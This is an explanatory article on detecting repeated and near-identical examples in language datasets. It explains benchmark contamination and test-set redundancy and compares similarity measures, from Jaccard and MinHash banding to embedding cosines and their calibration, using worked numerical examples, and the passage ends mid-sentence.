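# Finding repeated and near-identical examples in language datasets with similarity thresholds

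## What counts as a repeated example, and why it matters

A language dataset is a collection of texts used to train or test a language model. Each item, or example, may be a question, a sentence or a whole web page. Many datasets contain the same item more than once, because websites copy one another, examiners reuse old questions and new datasets borrow from the same older ones. Some repeats are identical, while others differ in one word or in nearly every word. The usual way to find them is to score the similarity of each pair of texts and flag every pair that scores at or above a chosen threshold. A short program can do this for a small dataset. Deciding what should count as a repeat is harder, and dataset builders have chosen quite different definitions.

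### Reading a benchmark score

Before training a model, developers divide their data into parts called splits. They train the model on the training split, compare versions of it on the validation split, and leave the test split alone until the end. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development, so a split used to decide when to stop training is not a test split, even if it is labelled one.

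A benchmark is a fixed test set on which many people score and compare their models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the method as doing anything you like with the training data, then ranking the models on the test data. This scheme fits language models less neatly because most of their training text comes from the web and from other people's datasets. A language model's training set is everything it trained on, which may be hundreds of millions of documents.

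Suppose a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on what test scores mean. Hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions for their own sake. The 86% matters as an estimate of how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, keeps the two quantities apart: "benchmark accuracy" is the score on the fixed questions, and "generalized accuracy" is the score on the wider population of similar ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies the arithmetic. Treat the questions as n independent random draws from that population, and a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.86 and n = 500 this comes to about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 89%. (Some people go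 on to read the 86% as a sign of reasoning ability in general. Stanford AIMS Lab treats that as a separate and larger leap, and finding repeats does nothing to justify it.)

The estimate assumes that the model did not see the test questions in training and that each question is a separate piece of evidence. If the model has seen the questions, a correct answer may come from memory, and the 86% is a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones. The second assumption matters because the n under the square root is the number of independent draws, which can be far smaller than the number of rows in the test set. Miller's example is MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, with 2,500 questions but only 250 distinct problems. Accounting for this repetition raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Those figures are for 2024 models, and the gap would differ for today's,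 but the formula would be the same.

Whether examples count as separate depends on the claim. In a medical case from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 observations if the claim is about new people.

### From identical text to shared topic

Suppose a dataset contains this invented item: "A baker sells 12 loaves at 3 euros each. How much money does the baker take in?" The answer is 36 euros. Five other invented items resemble it, from the strictest kind of repeat to the loosest.

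| Kind | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | a baker sells 12 loaves at 3 euros each how much money does the baker take in | 36 euros |
| Near-duplicate | A baker sells 12 loaves for 3 euros each. How much money does the baker take in? | 36 euros |
| Semantic duplicate | Loaves cost 3 euros apiece, and twelve customers each buy one. What does the bakery earn? | 36 euros |
| Template sibling | A baker sells 15 loaves at 4 euros each. How much money does the baker take in? | 60 euros |
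| Same topic only | A loaf takes 500 g of flour. How many loaves can a baker make from 6 kg? | 12 loaves |

Even finding exact duplicates requires deciding which differences to ignore, usually those in case, spacing and punctuation. In *Chinese-Jev*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepare training data for a small model that picks among fixed answers. They also sort the options of multiple-choice questions before comparing the questions, so that one with reshuffled options still matches its original. They leave rating scales in their original order because that order carries meaning. When matching items have conflicting answers, they remove the whole group.

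A single stray character prevents an exact match. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two copies of a news sentence that differ by little more than a comma. A comparison that tolerates small edits catches that pair, but it will usually miss a semantic duplicate, which has the same meaning in different words. Current practice still has this gap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open language models, describes a search of the training data for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in benchmark questions, and acknowledges that the search will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

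Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define "semantic duplicate" more broadly than the table does. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This includes a more general problem with the same algorithm, and arguably some template siblings.

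Items that share only a topic are not repeats, but a similarity score can still flag them. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of methods for breaking a text into separate claims, gives the example of "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927", which can pass a threshold of 0.80 though neither fact reveals the other. Some experimental evidence supports leaving such pairs alone. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a corpus for duplicates of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and found no real ones. When they trained a model on the corpus items most similar to those questions, its accuracy barely changed. This evidence is limited because the highest similarity score in the search was only about 0.4, so even the closest items were not very similar to the questions.

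The table is ordered by similarity in meaning. Sorting its five rows by wording instead would move the template sibling above the semantic duplicate, because the sibling changes two words out of seventeen, while the semantic duplicate shares only six words with the original. A single similarity score can't produce both orders.

### The dispute over template siblings

A model that has memorised "36 euros" will get the 15-loaf question wrong, but one that has learned to multiply loaves by price will get both questions right. Whether the two questions count as the same depends on whether the dataset builder is worried about memorised answers or learned methods.

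People who want variety tend to count siblings, examples that set the same task with different details, as repeats. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examines R-Zero, a training method that relies on machine-generated maths questions and penalises repetitive ones, using BLEU, a score for shared runs of words, to judge repetition. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 of the generated questions by the task they set, ignoring wording, notation and numbers. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, and BLEU had scattered the largest type across 22 clusters, which weakens a penalty that depends on cluster size. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) also want variety, in test questions that a model writes from textbook chapters. They show the model the questions already accepted from a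 chapter, tell it to avoid near-duplicates, and then filter out pairs whose similarity score passes a threshold. Such a filter can remove siblings whose answers differ, because it compares only the questions.

Wang and colleagues apply the opposite rule and treat items as different if a number changes or a "not" is added. This is sensible for a model that must choose between answers, because one such change can flip the right choice. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that several similarity scores kept flagging distinct maths and code problems that merely shared an opening or a template. The paper instead uses a much stricter rule, dropping a question only when its entire text appears inside another question. Even this removed 27.2% of the maths items and 7.5% of the code items.

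In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort cases by what would have prevented them, which seems the most useful way to frame the disagreement. If a test item reached the training data in any form, including a paraphrase or translation, keeping the item private would have prevented it. If the model has only trained on many items with the same template, privacy does not help, since nothing leaked. In that case, they want evaluators to change the names and numbers in the test items, run the model on both versions and report the difference.

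The objection about different answers is also weaker in some tasks than in others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a benchmark of scanned documents in which a model must name the type of each page. Two invoices on the same printed form have the same label even if the amounts differ. Larson and Leach count such template matches as duplicates, and they find that 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy among the training pages. A stricter definition would presumably give a lower figure.

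In a test set, siblings are a problem even when their answers differ, because a model that fails one will often fail the rest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about safety tests, where prompts from one template are correlated, so the prompt count overstates the evidence. A model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts has about a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without a failure. If the 520 prompts are instead 104 templates with five siblings each, and siblings always draw the same behaviour, that chance rises to 35%.

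### Repeats within a set and across sets

Cross-set overlap is a close match between items in two datasets, typically a test set and training data. It breaks the assumption that the model has not seen the test questions. Within-set redundancy is repetition among the items of one dataset. In a test set, it breaks the assumption that each question is separate evidence, even if the model has trained on nothing similar. In a training set, it breaks neither assumption, but Lee and colleagues found that it leads models to recite the repeated text.

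One text can cause both problems at once. In 2021, Lee and colleagues found a single 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in the training split of C4, a large web corpus, and 61 times in the validation split. Developers now clean their data far more thoroughly. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, has separate passes for identical documents, near-duplicates and repeated boilerplate. Even so, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the datasets that Olmo 3's developers used for later-stage training. The developers have since corrected this.

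Splitting a dataset at random turns redundancy within it into overlap between the splits. If a test item has one duplicate and 80% of all items go to training, the duplicate lands in the training split about four times out of five. Something like this appears to have happened in the scanned-document benchmark. Larson and Leach found nearly the same rate of overlap in the validation split as in the test split, and they conclude that the problem arose when the corpus was assembled. The remedy is to keep related items in the same split. Wang and colleagues do this with all items from one source text. *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025), a set of Romanian biology exam questions, retains and marks its duplicates, but keeps each group of them within one split.

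### The procedure in four steps

Finding repeats starts with choosing the unit of text to compare. For a multiple-choice question, this could be the question alone or the question with its answer options. Comparing questions alone risks matching unrelated items that both ask "Which of these statements is correct?", while including the options can miss a reused question with new options. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of exam questions for teachers, flags a pair if either comparison gives a match. By that rule, in many exam years more than 30% of the questions also appeared in another year. The tool in *CuratorKIT* (2026) compares instruction and response together for ordinary training examples, and adds the rejected response where people have marked one answer as better than another. A bad choice of unit can hide repeats. One of Lee and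 colleagues' methods looks for shared passages of at least 50 tokens, so it could not match even exact copies of the 90% of texts in one of their datasets that were shorter than that.

The next step is to score each pair of texts for similarity. Some scores count shared words or runs of words, as Jaccard similarity does, and others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts. A set of N items has N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The initial 4,663 algebra questions in *UGMathBench* (2025), a university maths benchmark, form 10.9 million pairs, which a computer can score quickly. The 360 million documents of C4 form about 65 quadrillion pairs, so large-scale tools use shortcuts to skip most of those that are unlikely to match.

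The third step is choosing the threshold. UGMathBench uses a separate value for each subject, such as 0.86 for algebra and 0.96 for set theory and logic, chosen by reading through sample pairs. Deduplication then cut the algebra set from 4,663 questions to 583. Homework exercises on the same technique look alike, so the similarity score alone can't show how many of the 4,080 discarded questions were copies and how many were different exercises built from the same template.

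The last decision is what to do with the flagged pairs. A builder may only count them, or may give all members of a group the same label and let users decide what to do with them, as with the Romanian questions. If A matches B and B matches C, all three usually end up in one group, even when A and C score well below the threshold. Builders who remove items must also choose which copy to keep. Lee and colleagues kept the copy in the test or validation split and deleted the one in training, while Olmo 3's developers kept the most recent version of each web page. Builders can also remove only some of the matches. *K2-Horizon*'s developers scanned its training data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results.

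## Scores based on shared words

The way to score a pair of texts that takes the least computation is to count the words they share. Such scores need no trained model, a person can check one by hand, and developers of large models still rely on them in 2026. They measure only wording. According to *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on searching large collections, finding texts with similar wording is a different problem from finding texts with "similar meaning", which takes other techniques.

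### Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity treats each text as a set of words. It divides the number of words in both sets by the number of distinct words in the two sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. For example, "the film is good" and "the film is not good" share four of five distinct words and score 4/5 = 0.8. Compared with the same first sentence, "the film was good" shares three of five distinct words and scores 3/5 = 0.6, while "this movie is great" shares only "is", out of seven distinct words, and scores 1/7 = 0.14. The sentence with the opposite meaning scores highest and the paraphrase lowest. With a threshold of 0.8, a dataset builder would remove the negation as a copy and keep the paraphrase. A negation lowers the score even less in longer texts. Adding "not" to a 40-word question in which no word repeats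 gives a score of 40/41, or 0.98.

A set of words also has no order, so any rearrangement of a text's words scores 1 against the original. *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) proposed comparing shingles instead. A shingle is a run of n consecutive words or characters, so the two-word shingles of "the film is good" are "the film", "film is" and "is good". The formula stays the same, with sets of shingles in place of sets of words. On two-word shingles the three film pairs score 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which are all lower than their single-word scores but rank the pairs in the same order. Sequences in different orders can still score 1. Broder's example is a, c, a, b, a and a, b, a, c, a, which have the same two-item shingles.

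The plain formula also ignores repetition inside a text, because a set holds each element once. Broder compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". On three-word shingles, the pair scores 43% if each distinct shingle counts once and 30% if every repeat counts separately. Two programs that both compute "Jaccard similarity on three-word shingles" can therefore give the same pair different scores.

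*Finding Similar Items* recommends making shingles long enough that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document. Five characters are enough for emails, and nine are safe for research articles. With single characters, almost all web pages would look alike, since they all use the same letters. Deleting spaces can also create false matches. Without spaces, the nine-character shingle "touchdown" appears both in a sentence about a plane ready for touch down and in one about a quarterback's touchdown.

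Long shingles have the opposite weakness. As Broder points out, changing one word alters every shingle that includes it, which for five-word shingles means five of them. Suppose an editor replaces a random share e of the words in a long text with words new to it, and no word repeats in either version. Then a share q = (1 − e)⁵ of the five-word shingles survives, and the Jaccard similarity between the two versions is q/(2 − q). This similarity falls to 0.8 when about one word in 43 has changed, compared with one in nine when it is computed on single words. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore much stricter on five-word shingles than on single words, and a threshold means little unless the builder also reports the shingle used.

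*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) documents a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, in which the same work can appear both as a clean transcription and as a machine-read scan in the old spelling. The developers looked for duplicates with five-word shingles and acknowledge that this method misses such pairs. By the formula above, even one misread word in ten would cut the score to 0.42, and a change of spelling across the whole text would lower it much further. They removed only 0.225% of the corpus and call that figure a lower bound.

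### A short question inside a long document

Jaccard similarity suits texts of similar length, because it can never exceed the size of the smaller shingle set divided by the size of the larger. At a threshold of 0.8, a text can only match others with between 80% and 125% as many distinct shingles. Suppose a 2,000-word web page contains a 40-word exam question, copied word for word. The question has 36 five-word shingles and the page has 1,996. If no shingle repeats within either text, they share 36 of 1,996 distinct shingles, and the score is 0.018. No practical threshold would catch this, although a model trained on the page is trained on the whole question.

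Broder's second measure, containment, corrects for this by dividing by the size of one set only:

C(A in B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The containment of the question in the page is 36/36 = 1, however long the page is. The measure is asymmetric, and the containment of the page in the question is still 0.018. A search for test items in training data should therefore use the number of shingles in the test item as the denominator.

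Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used both measures for a large open-weight language model. For the later stages of training, it computed Jaccard similarity on runs of seven characters, which it says can miss cases such as short questions embedded in long documents. For the web-scale data of the first stage, it used containment and removed any training document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item.

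That rule can catch a copy with one changed word and miss a copy with two. A 40-word question has 28 runs of 13 words, if each word counts as one token. Changing the twentieth word breaks 13 of those runs and leaves 15, or 54%, so the rule still catches the copy. Changing the fourteenth and twenty-seventh words breaks 26 runs and leaves two, or 7%, so the rule misses the copy. Lowering the required percentage or shortening the runs would catch it, but would also cause more false alarms. Containment is useless on long documents if the runs are single words, since nearly any long film review contains "the", "film", "is" and "good" somewhere.

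Containment also ignores where in the document the matches are. A page could contain many of a question's shingles in scattered places without containing the question. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores the positions of a sample of shingles from each text. If a passage is in both texts, its shingles occur in the same order with nearly the same spacing, so the difference between a shingle's positions in the two texts stays almost constant. The program looks for chains of matches with this property and scores a pair of texts by its longest chain.

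They tested it on deliberately hard cases. The positive cases were passages from a corpus, edited and then mixed with unrelated text. The negative cases were whole documents, shuffled or paraphrased until no shared stretch was longer than a sentence or two. They measured how often a method scores a positive case above a negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On research papers, estimated Jaccard similarity got 0.279, a count of shared shingles got 0.364, and the chains got 0.999. A result below 0.5 means that the method usually rated the shuffled copies as more alike than the genuine passages. The gap would be smaller on ordinary data, since the negatives were designed to score high on measures that ignore position. For someone removing repeats from a training set, a shuffled copy of a document may well count as a repeat.

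### Rare words and stopwords

Counting every word equally gives "the" as much influence as "quarterback". TF-IDF, which stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. In its most common form, the weight of a word w in a text d is

weight(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln(N / df(w))

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection and df is the number of texts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text has weight zero. Each text becomes a list of weights, one per word in the vocabulary, and the score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two lists: multiply the weights word by word, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists.

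cos(A, B) = Σ a_w b_w / (√Σ a_w² × √Σ b_w²)

In an invented collection of 1,000 film reviews, "the" occurs in 950 reviews, "is" in 800, "not", "was" and "this" in 500 each, "film" and "movie" in 400 each, and "good" and "great" in 250 each. "The film is good" scores 0.92 against "the film is not good", 0.91 against "the film was good" and 0.02 against "this movie is great". The weighting makes the paraphrase look even more different than before, because "film" and "movie" are now heavily weighted words that don't match. It also gives "not" relatively little weight because the word is fairly common.

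TF-IDF weights depend on the collection, so the same pair can score differently in different datasets. If the collection contained only the four film sentences, "not" would be a rare word and the negation would score 0.38. Adding documents to a dataset also changes the existing scores, which makes a TF-IDF threshold hard to reuse on another dataset. Olsen and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results that likewise favours rare words, but it did no better than chance on any of their three corpora.

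Many programs also delete stopwords, the most common words of a language, before comparing texts. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) did this in *Memorization vs. Generalization* when they looked for test items that resemble training items in several older datasets. One of these was SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model must sort into positive and negative. They computed the cosine similarity between the texts' word counts, with no extra weight for rare words. The training item "good movie ." and the test item "it 's still not a good movie ." scored 100%, because both consist of "good" and "movie" once the stopwords are deleted. With the stopwords kept, the pair would have shared two of seven distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.29.

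Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that their score can match texts with different meanings, but argue that it is adequate for finding simple leaks. The alternative is to judge similarity with a trained model, but they warn that this can become circular when the aim is to check how well trained models do.

Whether to delete stopwords depends on the task. *Finding Similar Items* describes a case where they are especially useful, which is recognising the same news article on different websites. A program can use each stopword and the two words after it as a shingle. Prose is full of stopwords, while an advertisement such as "Buy Sudzo" has none, so most of the shingles come from the article and the surrounding text has little effect on the comparison.

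### Word order

ROUGE is a family of scores for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones, and its member ROUGE-L takes order into account. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two texts, the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that list by the length of the reference text gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the other text gives precision, as in PaddleNLP's *rouge*, the manual page of one software implementation. A common way to combine the two is

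F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L, introduced by Lin (2004), compares texts by their longest common subsequence, so word order affects the score. In Lin's example, the reference sentence is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares the subsequence "police the gunman" with it and scores 3/4, while "the gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" and scores 2/4. Word-level Jaccard similarity ignores word order and gives both sentences 0.6. ROUGE-L ignores how far apart the matching words are. For example, A B C D E F G shares a four-letter subsequence with both A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D, although only the first keeps the four letters together. Lin's variant ROUGE-W gives extra credit for consecutive matches.

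Edit similarity counts changes instead of matches. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Lee and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text, counted in tokens:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / max(length of A, length of B)

Going from "the film is good" to "the film is not good" takes one insertion, so the edit similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. This score is sensitive to word order, sometimes too sensitive. Swapping the two halves of a 200-word text in which no word repeats gives an edit distance of 200 and an edit similarity of 0. Yet the two versions share 192 of their 200 distinct five-word shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.96. Whether the swapped version should count as a repeat depends on the purpose.

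The table below gives word-level scores for "the film is good" against the other three sentences, using the invented review collection for TF-IDF.

| Score | "the film is not good" | "the film was good" | "this movie is great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, single words | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Jaccard, two-word shingles | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Containment of the first sentence, single words | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
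| TF-IDF cosine | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L (F) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Edit similarity | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The negation ranks first and the paraphrase last in every row, so switching word-overlap formulas won't solve this problem. The scores do vary a lot between rows, and a threshold of 0.8 would flag one pair, two pairs or none, depending on the formula.

### MinHash signatures

These formulas compare one pair at a time, and large collections have too many pairs to compare them all. MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing is the usual shortcut for Jaccard similarity. It uses hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn any piece of text into a number that looks random.

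One method runs every shingle of a text through a hash function and keeps only the smallest number, then does the same for a second text with the same function. Broder proved that the two smallest numbers agree with probability equal to the Jaccard similarity of the texts. For example, "the film is good" and "the film is not good" have five distinct words between them, and each is equally likely to get the smallest number. If that word is "not", the minimums differ. If it is any of the other four, it occurs in both sentences and is the minimum for both. The minimums therefore agree with probability 4/5, which is the Jaccard similarity of the two sentences.

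One agreement or disagreement is too little to estimate similarity, so the program repeats this with many hash functions and stores the list of minimums, called the text's signature. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity, J. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), on a corpus of Somali web text, gives the standard error for a signature of k values as √(J(1 − J)/k), which is 0.0625 when k is 64 and J is 0.5. Signatures also save a lot of space. In an example from *Finding Similar Items*, the shingles of a 50,000-byte document take up 200,000 bytes, while a 1,000-byte signature is usually enough to estimate the similarity to within a few percent.

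Signatures make each comparison faster, but they don't reduce the number of pairs to compare. Locality-sensitive hashing does. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r values and, for each band, puts texts with identical values in the same bucket. Two texts that share at least one bucket become a candidate pair. Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford course on mining large datasets, describes candidates as the pairs that still need a similarity test, and the program skips all the others.

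*Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), on a language model for the energy industry, calculates the chance that a pair with Jaccard similarity s becomes a candidate by starting from the chance that it does not.

- One value agrees with probability s, so all r values in a band agree with probability s^r.
- A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
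- The pair becomes a candidate if at least one band matches, which has probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

The probability that a pair becomes a candidate follows an S-shaped curve as s increases. Using more values per band shifts the curve to the right, because long bands rarely match by accident, and using more bands shifts it to the left, because each band is another chance to match. The curve is steepest near s = (1/b)^(1/r), where the probability is a little under two in three.

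In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap between their corpus of German academic websites and other German datasets. They used the default settings of a popular tool, 14 bands of eight values, which have a nominal threshold of 0.8. With these settings, the chance that a pair becomes a candidate rises gradually with similarity instead of jumping at the threshold. It is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7 and 92% at 0.8, and it rises most steeply at about 0.72.

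Other projects have chosen quite different slopes. *Wieszcz-XIX*'s developers used 8 bands of eight, also with 0.8 in mind. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, who needed to find duplicates in a corpus of 553 million documents in order to score search agents fairly, used 73 bands of seven for a threshold of 0.7. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 for a threshold of 0.8 (they write the formula with the letters b and r the other way round). The formula gives these chances of becoming a candidate:

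| Bands × values | Used by | s = 0.5 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | *Wieszcz-XIX* | 3% | 13% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| 14 × 8 | Idahl and colleagues | 5% | 21% | 56% | 92% | >99.9% |
| 73 × 7 | Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues | 44% | 87% | 99.8% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 450 × 20 | Lee and colleagues | <0.1% | 2% | 30% | 99.5% | >99.9% |

The last row comes closest to a real threshold, with the chance of picking up a pair rising from 30% at a similarity of 0.7 to 99.5% at 0.8, but it requires 9,000 values per document instead of 112. With a smaller budget, a builder has to choose between missing true duplicates and collecting false ones. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues accepted a 44% chance of picking up pairs at 0.5 in order to miss almost none at 0.7.

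### Checking the candidates

Idahl and colleagues measured how many false candidates their settings produce. They sampled, from six comparisons between datasets, 53,490 candidate pairs whose texts still differed after normalisation, and computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair. Only 19% to 67% of the pairs reached 0.8, depending on the comparison. The highest share came from comparing their German web pages with those in FineWeb2, a large multilingual web corpus. These percentages understate how often a candidate of any kind is a real duplicate, because the sample excluded exact copies, but they show that the bucket step alone does not reliably identify near-duplicates.

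Even a 5% or 21% chance of being picked can let in many unwanted pairs, because dissimilar pairs usually far outnumber similar ones. If a collection has 1,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.85 and 5,000 with a similarity of 0.6, then 14 bands of eight would pick about 990 of the more similar pairs and about 1,050 of the less similar ones. More than half of the candidates would then be well short of 0.8.

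The remedy is to compute the exact score for each candidate and keep only the pairs that reach the threshold. This is practical because few pairs are left, and it means the bands only need to catch the pairs above the threshold, even if they let through others. *SomaliWeb v1* used 16 bands of four values, for which the formula gives a pair with a similarity of 0.5 a 64% chance of becoming a candidate, and then kept a pair only if its exact Jaccard similarity was at least 0.80. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also computed exact similarities for all their candidates.

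Some builders check candidates with the signatures instead. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines web datasets in many languages, uses the same 14 bands of eight values as Idahl and colleagues, then keeps the candidates whose estimated similarity exceeds 0.8. This removes most weak candidates without going back to the text. But an estimate from 112 values has a standard error of about 0.04 near the threshold, so a pair with a true similarity of 0.75 still passes roughly one time in ten.

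Others use the check to apply a different score. Lee and colleagues required an exact Jaccard similarity above 0.8 and then an edit similarity above 0.8. In the first stage of its training, Reflection checked MinHash candidates by token edit distance, which captures word order more fully than shingles do. Edit distance is slow to compute because the work grows with the square of the text's length in the worst case, and for very long documents and highly repetitive groups, Reflection sometimes removed documents without this check.

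A later check cannot recover a pair that never became a candidate. At a similarity of exactly 0.8, 14 bands of eight miss about 8% of pairs, and 8 bands of eight miss 23%. Idahl and colleagues therefore describe their overlap rates as a screen, not an upper limit. They found a candidate match in FineWeb2 for 11.3% of their German web pages. Some of those matches would fail an exact check at 0.8, and some pages with a true match in FineWeb2 are missing from the count.

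## Scores based on embeddings

Word overlap gave "the film is good" and "this movie is great" almost no similarity, since they share only the word "is". The usual remedy is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model called an encoder computes from texts. The encoder is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Reflection searched for duplicates by comparing runs of characters, and it acknowledges that this comparison does not assess meaning and that paraphrases and translations can score low. Embeddings can catch both, but their scores are harder to interpret than the share of words two texts have in common, and they make some of the same mistakes.

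### From text to vector

An encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its context. Many encoders then average the token vectors position by position, a step known as mean pooling, to get one vector for the whole text. This vector has the same length whether the text is a question or a page. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compares 24 encoders, whose vectors range from 384 to 4,096 numbers. Encoders also have a maximum input length. The encoder that *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) adapts to newspaper articles uses only the first 512 tokens, so two articles that share those tokens get the same vector even if they differ later.

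Developers train the encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase or translation, and pairs that don't. This contrastive training moves the vectors of matched texts closer together and those of unmatched texts apart, so the choice of pairs determines what counts as similar. Silcock and colleagues used different printings of the same news story as matched pairs. About two thirds of their unmatched pairs were hard cases, which look like copies but come from different stories.

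Training uses a margin of 0.2, so it pushes an unmatched pair apart only until its distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine, reaches 0.2. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. The objective therefore doesn't require unrelated texts to score near 0.

The cosine has the same formula as in the TF-IDF score, with the numbers of the two vectors in place of the word weights. Suppose an encoder produced vectors of two numbers each for three invented sentences:

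- "The bakery opens at eight": (3, 4)
- "The baker starts selling at eight": (4, 3)
- "My train was late again": (4, −3)

Each vector has length 5, the square root of 3² + 4². The two bakery sentences have a cosine of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. The first bakery sentence and the train sentence have a cosine of (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0. Doubling the vector (3, 4) to (6, 8) would change neither result, because the cosine depends only on direction. In a TF-IDF vector each position belongs to one word, so a person can see which words produced a score, but the positions in an embedding don't correspond to individual words.

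### Why a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Trained encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0, with typical deviations of about 1/√d, where d is how many numbers each vector has. For vectors of 768 numbers that is 0.036, and a cosine of 0.8 would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship. Adding 10 to the first number of each of the three invented vectors imitates the crowding and gives (13, 4), (14, 3) and (14, −3). The bakery pair now scores 0.996, and the first bakery sentence scores 0.87 against the train sentence. The order of the pairs is the same, but a threshold of 0.8 now accepts both.

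Training settings partly determine how tightly the vectors crowd together. The E5 encoders, for example, were trained with each cosine divided by a "temperature" of 0.01 before the scores were converted into probabilities. With this setting, a matched text whose cosine is only 0.05 higher than an unmatched text's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the probability, so training does little to push the two scores further apart.

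Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosines from six common encoders with human similarity ratings. The test used 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, with the ratings rescaled from 0–5 to 0–1. The encoders put the pairs in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.813 to 0.864 (1 would be perfect agreement), but their cosine values differed widely. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above, while the share with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5% with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

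| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with cosine ≥ 0.8 | Precision at 0.8, raw | Precision at 0.8, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 78.9–80.6% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 78.9–83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 84.9–85.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 83.1–84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 83.1–85.9% |
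| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 78.9–82.8% |

Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at 0.8 or above. The e5-base encoder ranks pairs best but has nearly the worst precision at a raw threshold of 0.8, so a threshold borrowed from another encoder can be unreliable even when the ranking is good. The average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another.

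Tacheny's remedy leaves the embeddings alone and translates the score. For each encoder, Tacheny fitted a function g that converts a cosine into an estimated human rating, using 5,749 other rated pairs and minimizing the squared difference between g's output and the ratings. The function may never decrease, so it cannot reverse the order of two pairs. Tacheny tried three kinds:

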